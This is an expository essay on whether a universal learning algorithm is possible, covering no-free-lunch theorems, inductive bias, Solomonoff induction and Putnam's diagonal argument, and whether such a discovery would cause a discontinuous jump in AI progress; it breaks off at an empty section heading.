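# Whether a Universal Learning Algorithm Is Possible, and Whether Discovering One Would Cause a Sudden Jump in AI

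## What a universal learning algorithm would be, and what counts as a jump

A universal learning algorithm would be a single procedure that could learn any task from data. Whether one is possible depends on what "any task" covers, and researchers who argue about it often have different guarantees in mind. Some people expect that discovering such an algorithm would make AI far more capable almost at once, while others reply that it is mathematically impossible.

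Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly over part of this in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. People play chess badly compared with computers, for instance, because they lack the memory to search through enough moves. According to The Decoder's news report *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

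"Universal intelligence" already had a technical meaning. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their range takes in every environment that a computer program could generate. They deliberately left limits on time and memory out of the definition. Hassabis was defending something else. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. His claim was that the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, able to carry out any program.)

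LeCun gave his considered answer two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), written with three co-authors. He and his co-authors deny that they confused the two ideas, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its finite memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

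Much of this dispute comes from different assumptions about resources. Hassabis describes what an architecture could do with unlimited resources, while LeCun describes what it does with limited ones, so both descriptions can be true. The Turing-machine argument is also limited, because a machine that can run every program may still have no good way to find the right one from a modest number of examples. An ordinary laptop, for example, is close to a Turing machine, but it learns nothing until someone installs a learning algorithm on it.

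### Learners and the models they produce

A learning algorithm, or learner, turns observed data into predictions or actions on cases it has not seen. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a learner's input as training data and its output as, usually, another program that performs some task. One of the book's examples is a spam filter. Suppose a user has marked 1,000 emails as spam or not spam. A simple learner counts how often each word appears in each group and outputs a list of suspicious words. That list, together with the rule for applying it, is the trained model, which can then sort new mail without running the learner again.

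A different learner could just memorise the 1,000 emails. Its model would make no mistakes on them but would be useless on any new message that wasn't an exact copy of an old one. People want a learner to succeed on cases outside its training data, which is called generalisation.

A learner needs more than data to generalise, because many rules fit the same 1,000 emails perfectly. One rule looks for suspicious words. Another might count the characters in the message and check a long table of which lengths mean spam. The two rules classify email 1,001 differently, and the first 1,000 emails can't show which is right. The learner therefore needs an inductive bias, which is a preference for some patterns over others that fit equally well. The word-counting learner has a strong inductive bias because it ignores length, word order and time of day.

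Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate the point with animals. Rats that fall ill after eating an unfamiliar food avoid it afterwards, but rats that receive an electric shock after eating do not. They seem to have a built-in expectation that food can cause nausea but not shocks. Hungry pigeons in an experiment by the psychologist B. F. Skinner had no such bias to keep them from learning a false connection. A machine fed them at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and each bird kept repeating whatever it had been doing when the food first arrived. A strong bias makes learning easier where the bias is correct, but it makes the learner less flexible everywhere else.

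Training compute is the amount of calculation the learner uses to produce its model. If the 1,000 emails average 200 words, the word counter needs about 200,000 counting steps. Training the largest language models takes more than a trillion times as many operations. A learner can be better by making fewer errors with the same compute or by using less compute to make the same number of errors.

Large language models can learn new tasks without any change to their stored parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a user can paste in twenty emails, labelled according to a private rule absent from the model's training data, and ask it to label a twenty-first. The model will often answer correctly. An ordinary training algorithm can therefore produce a model that is itself a learner, so a very general learner might emerge from training without anyone designing it.

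Keeping learner and model apart also helps with claims about specialisation. Goldfeder and colleagues write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. That is a claim about trained models, and one learning algorithm could in principle train both. The paper in fact accepts that methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on knowledge of a domain. Its argument is that a protein system still gains from concentrating on proteins, however little its designers know about them. (The paper separately doubts that any single architecture will serve for everything.)

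### Four meanings of "universal"

In the most demanding sense of "universal", a learner would have to beat chance on every conceivable problem. For the spam filter, this would mean every possible way of labelling every possible email, including labellings with no pattern. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use a slightly stricter version, in which some fixed number of examples would be enough for the learner to probably reach a low error, whatever process had generated them. No-free-lunch theorems rule such a learner out, and *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) puts their textbook's version into a form that a computer can check. The idea is that for any spam learner, one can imagine a mailbox in which every unseen email has the opposite label to the one its model predicts.

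A more modest guarantee covers only patterns that a computer program could produce. For example, incoming email can be recorded as a sequence of digits, with 1 for each spam message and 0 for each legitimate one. A predictor uses the digits so far to give a probability for the next. Some sequences are computable, meaning that a program could print them digit by digit. The alternating sequence 010101... is computable, and so are the binary digits of π. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg calls a predictor universally reliable if it converges to the correct next digit on every computable sequence. The definition in *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) also covers chance processes with computable probabilities. If each message has an independent 30% chance of being spam, the predicted probability of spam must converge to 30%. The definition sets no time limit, so a universally reliable predictor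 could be wrong for a very long time first. The guarantee also doesn't apply if no program generates the data, and Sterkenburg considers it hard to judge whether nature is computable in that way.

One can drop the assumption about nature and compare the predictor with its rivals. A predictor that gave probability *p* to what actually happened has a loss of −log *p*. Its regret against a rival is its total loss minus the rival's total loss on the same sequence. Someone who always says 50% loses 1 bit per email (with logarithms to base 2). A rival who always gives 90% to the right answer loses about 0.15 bits per email, so after 100 emails the regret is about 85 bits, and it keeps growing. For each computable rival, the regret of Sterkenburg's universally optimal predictor would never exceed a fixed limit, whatever the sequence and however long it is. The limit can differ between rivals. The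 optimal predictor may still do badly in absolute terms on a sequence that every computable rival predicts badly. Solomonoff induction is the best-known attempt at both of Sterkenburg's guarantees. This ideal predictor weighs all programs, giving shorter ones more weight, and no computer can run it exactly.

In everyday use, "universal" often means only that one method does well on most tasks people face. Such a method is better called a general-purpose learner, because it isn't guaranteed to work on all conceivable tasks. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this kind of generality is a matter of degree and is meaningful only relative to some scope of tasks. He compares the mind to a fit person's body, which can run, swim and climb Everest but couldn't survive on Venus. People are very good at finding a short round trip through a handful of points on a map, for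 example, but when asked for the longest trip through the same points, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb.

A proof that a universal learning algorithm is impossible in one of these senses may not apply to another. The no-free-lunch argument relies on mailboxes that no one will ever have, so by itself it cannot show that a general-purpose learner is impossible. Solomonoff induction has guarantees over a vast class of sequences, but it is not a practical way to sort mail.

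### What counts as a jump

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by the research group AI Impacts, proposes measuring a discontinuity, or sudden jump, by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. On one rating list, chess programs made a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years.

The size of a jump can be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the error rate of the best spam filters has been falling by one percentage point a year, and a new algorithm cuts it from 12% to 4% in one step, that is a discontinuity of eight years. If the error rate had been falling by four points a year, the same improvement would be a discontinuity of only two years. The measure therefore depends on the metric and on how one extends the earlier trend, which AI Impacts says is a matter of judgement.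 It doesn't work where there was no earlier progress to extend. For example, the first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress but is of no interest. AI Impacts treats cases like this separately. It regards jumps of more than about ten years as rare.

Progcan be very fast without being discontinuous. If a capability has doubled every four months for years and doubles again in the next four, it is on trend, even if the result is startling. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI. In his example, systems that could push economic growth to 50% would come before systems that could push it to 100%, probably by years. The essay adds that progress could still be continuous if the gap were shorter.

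Progress could also speed up through feedback, if AI systems that help with AI research make each advance come a little sooner than the last. AI Impacts notes that this is not strictly a discontinuity, since no single step departs far from the one before it, although a strong enough loop could look much like one to people living through it. Such a loop would not need a universal learning algorithm or any other single great discovery, because many small improvements could drive it.

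### The one-algorithm argument

Chollet spells out what would follow if universal intelligence existed and the human brain were an implementation of it. Finding that algorithm would be the goal of AI research, and the field would become "a riddle to be solved". Chollet rejects this picture. Those who accept something like it have a reason to expect a jump, which AI Impacts discusses under the name "one algorithm". A simple technology may take only a few steps to discover, perhaps one, and if the technology is also valuable then each step should bring enormous progress. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

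1. There exists a learner that does well at nearly everything people want done.
2. This learner is simple enough for one discovery to yield it.
3. Nobody has discovered it yet.
4. Its first working version would be far ahead of the systems that exist at the time.
5. Nothing would slow its use.

Theorems about whether such a learner can exist mostly apply to the stricter meanings of "universal". For a general-purpose learner, the relevant evidence is empirical. Some experiments test whether real data share patterns that a single inductive bias can exploit, and whether neural networks have that bias. Other evidence comes from contests between general and specialised systems, and from the human brain, a single organ that can learn languages, plumbing and chess.

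AI Impacts lists reasons people give for thinking that intelligence is simple, including that it evolved relatively quickly and that the board game Go may require nearly all the mental moves needed for much other intellectual work. Results on computing time also matter, because a learning algorithm can be short to write down but too slow to be practical.

AI Impacts raises the possibility that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, already is the universal learning algorithm and lacks only hardware and adjustment. If so, the main discovery has already been made, and one might expect continuous progress from here. Opinion was divided at the start of 2026 on how close current systems were to human-level AGI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had said in December that a "minimal" AGI could arrive as early as 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that at the World Economic Forum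 in Davos in January, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun said that large language models were not a path to it. Such remarks go out of date quickly because they describe the models available at the time.

The record of earlier breakthroughs is the best guide to how large a head start a first version would have. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists ten events in the history of technology that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress on some metric, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. Measurements of how much computation past AI algorithms saved are more directly relevant, as are experiments in which a network suddenly begins to generalise partway through training. However, a jump within one training run need not produce a jump from one generation of systems to the next.

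How quickly a new learner comes into use depends partly on how much computation it needs for training and how much suitable hardware is already in place. Software is easy to copy, so a learner that ran well on existing chips could spread within weeks, but one that needed new chips or years of fresh data would take longer.

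## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

A small example shows why no learner can beat chance on every conceivable problem. Suppose a spam filter checks only whether an email contains a link, whether it has an attachment, and whether the sender is in the user's address book. There are then eight kinds of email. Each kind can be labelled spam or legitimate, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings. The user reveals the labels of five kinds, and the learner has to guess the other three.

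Eight labellings agree with the five known labels, because each of the three unseen kinds could be either spam or legitimate. The table lists these labellings and the mistakes two learners make under each. Learner A guesses spam for all three unseen kinds, and learner B guesses spam, legitimate, spam.

| Kind 6 | Kind 7 | Kind 8 | Mistakes by A | Mistakes by B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| spam | spam | spam | 0 | 1 |
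| spam | spam | legitimate | 1 | 2 |
| spam | legitimate | spam | 1 | 0 |
| spam | legitimate | legitimate | 2 | 1 |
| legitimate | spam | spam | 1 | 2 |
| legitimate | spam | legitimate | 2 | 3 |
| legitimate | legitimate | spam | 2 | 1 |
| legitimate | legitimate | legitimate | 3 | 2 |

Each unseen kind is spam in four of the eight rows, and both learners make 12 mistakes in 24 guesses. Any other set of three guesses would also produce 12 mistakes, whatever the five known labels were and however the learner used them. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With *n* inputs, *k* possible labels and *m* inputs already seen, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit the data, and *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give any particular label to a particular unseen input.

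### The averaged theorems

Cullen Schaffer published a theorem of this kind in 1994 and called it a "conservation law for generalization performance". Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) proved the version that people usually cite. If every possible problem counts equally and a learner is scored by its error on inputs outside the training set, then all learners have the same expected error as random guessing, which is 50% for yes/no labels and (*k* − 1)/*k* for *k* labels. The result also covers noisy problems, where, for example, the same kind of email is sometimes spam and sometimes not.

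Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that the theorem holds when the score counts mistakes but can fail for other scores. Suppose the labels are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the penalty is the squared distance from the truth. Always guessing 5 then does better on average than always guessing 0, even if every problem counts equally.

Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation. They hide part of the training data, train each method on the rest, and keep the method that makes the fewest mistakes on the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the method that makes the most. By Wolpert's theorem, the two do equally well on average over all problems. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, admits that it is difficult to produce a problem on which anti-cross-validation wins,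 and hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. But because the averages are equal, the total margin by which anti-cross-validation wins on some problems must equal the total margin by which cross-validation wins on others.

Wolpert and William Macready proved a counterpart for search in 1997. A search algorithm looks for the lowest value of an unknown function by evaluating one point at a time, using the values so far to choose the next point. Every search algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible functions. An algorithm that always heads downhill finds low points no faster than one that always heads uphill, because the values already seen give no information about the values elsewhere. According to *From Performance to Understanding* (2025), the theorem doesn't apply to continuous optimisation, since classes of continuous functions cannot satisfy its assumptions.

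Wolpert also gives a formula for the case where some problems are more likely than others. If P(*f*) is the probability of meeting problem *f*, and *s*(*A*, *f*) is the score of algorithm *A* on it, then the expected score of *A* is the sum of P(*f*) × *s*(*A*, *f*) over all problems. P(*f*) depends on the world and not on the algorithm, so an algorithm does well if it scores highly on the problems that come up often. Researchers have put thousands of person-years into the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of points. On Wolpert's account, that work has presumably fitted their algorithms to the kinds of map they care about.

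The tie between learners depends on the equal weighting. If the all-spam row in the table is twice as likely as any other, it has probability 2/9 and each other row has 1/9. Any given unseen kind is then spam with probability 5/9, so learner A has an expected error of 4/9, and a learner that guesses "legitimate" three times has 5/9. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove that some learner also has an expected error below 50% when the weights favour short programs, as they do in Solomonoff induction. The error may be only slightly below 50%, and they call this result "extremely weak".

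Equal weighting is also a very strong assumption about the world. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of someone who has seen a blue sky for 1,000 years. Under equal weighting, that person must consider a green sky just as likely tomorrow. Accepting equal weighting means assuming from the start that nothing can be learned from data about unseen cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the averaged theorem has little significance if it means only that all learners are equal in a universe where learning is impossible.

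Wolpert uses the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the world. He adds that unequal weights, by themselves, are not enough to determine which algorithm to use. The table supports this, since doubling the weight of the all-legitimate row would have favoured the opposite learner. And if only the all-spam and all-legitimate rows were possible, and they were equally likely, each unseen kind would still be spam half the time, so every learner would still tie even with the other six rows ruled out.

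Wolpert therefore thinks that people who use a learner must show that it suits the problems they will meet, or admit that they have no formal justification for it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden is on Wolpert, because anyone who calls all learners equivalent needs a reason for weighting problems equally. They also see little reason to believe that nature draws learning problems from any fixed distribution.

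### A version without averaging

*Understanding Machine Learning* contains a no-free-lunch theorem that doesn't require weighting the problems. For any learner, and any number of training examples up to half the number of possible inputs, there is some problem on which that learner does badly but another learner succeeds perfectly. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, proves a close variant in which doing badly means an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

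To prove this, suppose the learner gets 1,000 examples from a mailbox with 2,000 possible emails, all equally likely to arrive, and each of the 2,000 is labelled by tossing a coin. The examples cover at most half of the emails, so a new email is unfamiliar with probability at least 1/2, and the learner guesses wrong on unfamiliar emails half the time. Its expected error, averaged over all possible labellings, is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least one labelling must give an expected error of 1/4 or more, and that labelling is the bad problem. Its error depends on which examples the learner happens to get, but can never exceed 1, so to average at least 1/4 it must be above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

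The proof uses the coins only to find the bad labelling and doesn't assume that real mailboxes are random. The rival learner that succeeds could be a trivial one that ignores the data and always outputs the bad labelling, which is correct for this one mailbox.

The two theorems are easy to confuse. Wolpert's shows that no learner is better than any other if all problems count equally. The textbook's theorem doesn't need that assumption, but it shows only that every learner fails on some problem, so some learners may still be far better than others. This definitely happens in some settings, such as predicting endless sequences of digits. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot showing that for every computable predictor, another does well on all the same sequences and on others too, so predictors can keep getting better without any being the best.

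The failure in the textbook's theorem also depends on the number of examples. In the mailbox above, a learner that only memorised emails would make almost no mistakes after 100,000 examples, since it would have seen practically all 2,000 emails. Sutherland notes that there may be no single problem on which a given learner fails forever. The theorem rules out a fixed number of examples that would be enough for every problem. Ben David (2024), who co-wrote the textbook, states in lecture slides that no learning algorithm can be guaranteed to succeed on all learnable tasks.

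The proof also assumes that emails are spread evenly over many possibilities, whereas real inputs tend to be much more concentrated. One measure of this is Rényi entropy, which is low when a few inputs account for most of the data. According to *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025), the original theorem no longer holds for data known to have low Rényi entropy. Under the modified theorem that replaces it, a sufficient number of examples can be far smaller than the number of possible inputs.

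### Learning a bias from earlier problems

Perhaps a learner could learn the inductive bias it needs. A spam filter trained on thousands of mailboxes might learn that links usually mean spam, and could start on the next mailbox with that bias.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same theorem applies to learning from earlier problems. A learner might have seen the complete, correct labelling of nine out of ten mailboxes, each with the eight kinds of email from the table. The tenth could have any of 256 labellings. Each of these, added to the nine known ones, makes exactly one possible history of all ten mailboxes. If all histories count equally, the nine solved mailboxes give no information about the tenth. To prove the general case, Ebtekar and colleagues number every labelling, here from 0 to 255. Predicting the next mailbox then becomes an ordinary learning problem in which the mailboxes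 are the inputs and the 256 numbers are the possible labels, so the original count applies again.

They make the same point with a toy model of evolution. Each creature carries a fixed rule that turns any whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. Every day the environment presents one number, and only the creatures whose rule returns that same number survive. Suppose the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. About 288 quintillion different rules pass all three tests. If the population began with every possible rule in equal proportion, exactly one survivor in 19 passes when a new number comes up on the fourth day, the same fraction as if there had been no selection on the first three days.

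Ebtekar and colleagues don't think real evolution began this way. Molecules can form simple computing machines, perhaps even in the primordial soup, so simple rules would have been more common from the start. A population that starts out favoring simple rules does better than chance when the tests are simple.

Learning from earlier problems works in practice because real mailboxes resemble one another. But a learner can exploit the resemblance only if it already gives some weight to the possibility that new problems will be like old ones. That first bias has to come from somewhere other than the data, such as a designer or the physics of early life. A universal learner therefore can't start without any bias, but its starting bias needn't be narrow or complicated. The bias that Ebtekar and colleagues favour, towards short programs, takes only a few words to state.

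### Whether the theorems rule out general AI

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, used the theorem to support LeCun's position in a 2022 interview. He argued that if general AI means a system that is good at literally anything, mathematicians have proved that it cannot exist. But he said that the proof covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody needs done, and that there is no such proof for the tasks people care about. He still doubted that one system would ever handle everything from protein folding to conversation, because experience at the time showed that trained networks transferred best to closely related tasks. The theorem doesn't support this doubt, and newer networks could overturn it.

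In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that because every learner has a bias, "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies which tasks count and how often each comes up. One of the paper's theorems shows that if an agent might face any mixture of a finite set of tasks, its worst possible expected score is its score on its worst task, since a mixture can consist of that task alone. This is true of every agent, however capable, and it is no obstacle to someone who specifies the tasks. Majumdar calls unqualified claims about general AI undefined, not false.

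Majumdar also writes that an algorithm which performs well on some tasks must perform poorly on the complementary ones, but the shortfall on those can be negligible. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to put yes/no labels on 1,000 inputs. Fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰ of them, or less than one in 10¹⁵⁰, have a description shorter than 500 bits. Even if a learner made no mistakes on any of these regular labellings, its average error on all the others would only have to exceed 50%, the error rate of random guessing, by less than one part in 10¹⁵⁰ to bring its average over all labellings back to 50%.

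The online essay *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* presents the theorem as being about functions generated by secretly rolling dice. It then describes a hypothetical AI that does the work of the world's whole research system a thousand times faster. This AI would be no better than anyone else at guessing the dice rolls, but that is a different task from inventing things and carrying out plans, so its existence wouldn't conflict with the theorem.

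Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that an AI good at "literally anything computable" is not feasible. The version of the theorem that averages over all problems doesn't quite show this, because those problems include patternless ones, and limits on learning everything computable need a different proof. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that the theorem favours specialised systems, which is part of their case for having separate AIs handle proteins and laundry.

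The averaged theorem can't support the second argument, because specialised methods also average out to chance. If every possible mapping from protein sequences to shapes counted equally, a program that uses knowledge of real proteins would on average do no better on unseen sequences than random guessing or a program written for an unrelated task. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates this by drawing each classifier's performance across all distributions as a curve. The area under the curve is the same for every classifier, whether general-purpose or specialised.

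If a specialist beats a general method on real proteins, it does so because it is better at exploiting their particular regularities. Whether a general-purpose learner can discover the same regularities from data, and how much data and computation it needs, depends on the proteins and the learner. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. But this assumes that every task needs its own energy, and tasks with something in common can share what the system has learned. They also point to negative transfer, in which training on several tasks at once makes a system worse at some of them. Negative transfer has been observed on real tasks, so it is better evidence for specialisation than the theorem is.

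So these theorems neither refute nor support the first premise of the one-algorithm argument, that some learner does well at nearly everything people want done. That premise is true only if the tasks people care about have enough in common for one bias to suit them. Sutherland remarks that the world is not uniformly random and that experience shows some kinds of model work better than others, but how much structure real datasets share has to be measured.

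### Justification relative to assumptions

Sterkenburg and Grünwald try to explain how one learning method can be more sensible than another despite the theorems. They distinguish two kinds of learning procedure. A data-only procedure takes in data and outputs a prediction rule, so any bias it has must be built in. Many standard methods also need a second input, called a model, in which the user states which rules are worth considering. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to data-only procedures, but they apply to these standard methods only once the user has supplied a model.

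The simplest such method is empirical risk minimisation. The user lists candidate rules, and the method picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. If the examples are independent draws from the same source, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most √(ln *N* / (2*n*)), where *N* is the number of rules and *n* is the number of examples. With a million rules and 1,000 emails, the gap is at most about 8 percentage points. With 100,000 emails, it is below 1 point. The bound holds for every possible source of emails.

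By the same mathematics, a method that picks the rule with the most training mistakes converges on the worst rule on the list. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it an "aberration" to say that the two methods are equally justified. A similar guarantee favours cross-validation over anti-cross-validation.

Wolpert objects that guarantees of this type usually cover error on all inputs, including those already seen. They also hold the problem fixed and average over data sets, although in practice the user has the data set and doesn't know the problem. He argues that nobody can use them to draw conclusions about unseen inputs, given the actual data, without an assumption about which problems are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that error on all inputs and error on unseen inputs are often nearly the same in practice.

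The guarantee and the averaged theorem can both be true because the guarantee only compares the chosen rule with the others on the list. If the labels are patternless, practically every rule on a list of modest length is wrong about half the time, so the best rule is hardly better than the worst. Picking the best one helps only if the list contains a good rule, so a user with reason to believe that it does can also trust the method.

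This justification is not absolute, because someone still has to defend the choice of list. A defence will usually appeal to earlier experience, but drawing conclusions from that experience also required assumptions, which need defending in turn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this. They say the remaining question is the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century when he asked what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. On their view, machine learning inherits that problem and the theorems don't make it worse.

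They acknowledge that their account fits neural networks less well. A large network can represent an enormous range of rules, rather than a short list that its designer wrote down as plausible. Some of the rules it can represent fit the training data but fail everywhere else. Which rule it learns depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture. This makes it hard to separate the method from the model, or to state the network's assumptions in advance.

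## The ideal universal predictor and why no program can match it

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's account leaves the user to choose which rules to consider. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, considers every rule that a computer program can express. In the long run, its predictions are never much worse than those of any program, but no predictor that a computer can run has the same guarantee.

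### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. Lattimore and Hutter compare two strings of a million digits. One is all 1s and has a very short description, "one million ones". The other is produced by coin tosses and would probably need a description about a million bits long, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use. The first million binary digits of π look as irregular as coin tosses, but a short program can calculate them, so their complexity is low.

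Most strings resemble the coin tosses because, as with the labellings of 1,000 inputs, there are far too few short descriptions to go round.

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But by definition, no program under a million bits can output that string. In practice, people can only find upper limits. The size of a compressed file plus its decompression program is one such limit, but a shorter program might still exist.

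### A weighted mixture of all programs

In the email sequence, 1 stands for spam and 0 for a legitimate message. Suppose only three programs exist: a 3-bit program that prints 1111..., a 4-bit program that prints 1010..., and a 5-bit program that prints 11001100....

A program of *L* bits gets weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The three weights here are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, a ratio of 4 : 2 : 1. The probability of a digit is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs printing that digit.

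All three programs start with 1. The 3-bit and 5-bit programs print 1 as the second digit, so the probability of a 1 there is 5/7, or 71%. If the second digit is 1, the 4-bit program is ruled out, and the probability that the third digit is also 1 is 4/5. If the third digit is 0 instead, only the 5-bit program is left, and the predictor uses that program's output as its prediction from then on.

Solomonoff induction does this with every possible program, including those that output probabilities instead of definite digits. After each digit arrives, it multiplies the weight of such a program by the probability the program gave that digit, so bad predictions reduce the program's influence gradually instead of eliminating it at once.

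There are infinitely many programs, so their weights could add up to infinity. To prevent this, programs are written in a code in which no program is the beginning of another. A run of fair coin tosses then has a 2⁻ᴸ chance of spelling out a given program of *L* bits, and it can't spell out two programs at once, so the weights add up to at most 1. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) define the probability of some data as the chance that a universal computer, fed with coin tosses as its program, prints output that begins with those data.

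### Why its regret is limited

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let *w* be the weight of one program in the mixture, and let *P*(*x*) be the probability that this program gives to the whole sequence *x*. The probability that the mixture gives to *x*, called *M*(*x*), is the sum of weight times probability over all programs. No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term:

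*M*(*x*) ≥ *w* × *P*(*x*)

Taking −log of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log *M*(*x*) ≤ −log *P*(*x*) + log(1/*w*)

A predictor's total loss is −log of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. The mixture's regret, which is its loss minus the program's, is therefore at most log(1/*w*), or *L* bits for a program of *L* bits. In the example with three programs, the mixture gave 110 a probability of 5/7 × 1/5 = 1/7, for a loss of 2.8 bits. This is well within the 5-bit bound for the 5-bit program.

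The bound holds on every sequence, including one chosen by an adversary. It also limits the number of mistakes, because the mixture loses at least 1 bit whenever it gives the true digit a probability of 50% or less. If a 1,000-bit program prints the whole sequence, that program has no loss, so the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits and makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is. Lattimore and Hutter note that the bound cannot be used to tell when the mistakes will come. For sequences that involve chance, Leike and Hutter cite a similar result. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities would make *E* errors on average, Solomonoff induction makes *E* plus an excess that grows only with the square root of *E*.

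Sterkenburg argues that this guarantee does little to justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. The proof works for any set of weights, as long as every program's weight is above zero. The weights must eventually shrink, since infinitely many of them add up to no more than 1, but they could shrink in an order other than that of program length.

### When specialised knowledge pays

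A rival program 1,000 bits long can beat the universal predictor by at most about 1,000 bits in total. Over a billion emails, that averages at most about a millionth of a bit per email, a negligible amount.

For a hundred emails, the same bound is useless. A predictor that says 50% every time loses only 100 bits in total, and the bound allows the universal predictor to lose up to 1,000 bits more than the rival. The rival might have the user's contacts and habits built in and classify all hundred emails correctly, while the universal predictor does no better than chance.

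Real specialised programs are also much longer than 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters of text. One megabyte of code is 8 million bits, so against a rival that size the bound could still allow an average regret of 1 bit per email after 8 million emails. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that these "constants" become large when the rival is a specialised method that uses background information.

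Specialised knowledge therefore helps most when data are scarce or early mistakes have serious consequences. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in one controlled by a universal AI that started with no knowledge of Earth, even though that AI would do better than Google's driving system in environments unrelated to driving.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

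In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that no computer program could be a universal predictor. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find formal rules for inductive reasoning. Putnam thought such rules should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern. He proved that no set of rules can meet both requirements.

For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct an endless sequence of binary digits on which it never gives the true digit a probability above 50%. The first digit is the one the predictor considers less likely before it has seen any data, or either digit if it gives both 50%. Each later digit is chosen the same way, after the predictor has seen all the digits before it.

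The sequence is computable, because a program can produce it by running the predictor and reversing its answers. That program predicts the sequence perfectly. The original predictor loses at least 1 bit on every digit, so its regret against the program grows without limit.

For example, one simple predictor picks whichever digit has been more common so far, and picks 0 if there is a tie. It starts with a tie and predicts 0, so the first digit is 1. It then predicts 1, so the second digit is 0. The counts are now tied again, so the cycle repeats. The resulting sequence, 101010..., has an obvious pattern, but this predictor gets every digit wrong.

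A programmer could repair the predictor by adding a rule for alternating digits. But the repaired version is also a program, so the same construction produces a new sequence that defeats it. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine". Predicting at random doesn't help either, because a program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and always output the digit it is less likely to predict.

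Solomonoff induction avoids the argument only because it isn't computable. If a computer could run it, the construction would produce a computable sequence on which its loss grew without limit, contradicting the bound.

### How far the failures extend

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves that such failures are not isolated. Suppose two players build an endless sequence by taking turns to add one or more digits. The first player wins if a given computable predictor eventually gets every digit right. The second player can always win by running the predictor after each of the first player's moves and adding the digit it doesn't predict, so that the predictor makes a mistake in every round.

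The second player also wins if the predictor is allowed to keep making mistakes as long as they become vanishingly rare. On each turn, the second player adds enough wrongly predicted digits that the predictor has been wrong about at least half of the digits so far. When the second player has a winning strategy that a computer can follow, mathematicians call the set of sequences that win for the first player "effectively meagre". Belot concludes that for every computable predictor, failure on computable sequences is incomparably more common than success.

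"More common" does not mean more numerous here, because each computable predictor succeeds on infinitely many computable sequences and fails on equally many. The result also doesn't show which sequences people are likely to meet. Belot quotes Lenore and Manuel Blum's remark that the sequences machines can learn to predict are in essence "the ones that can be computed rapidly", and those may include most of the sequences that matter.

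### Whether approximations help

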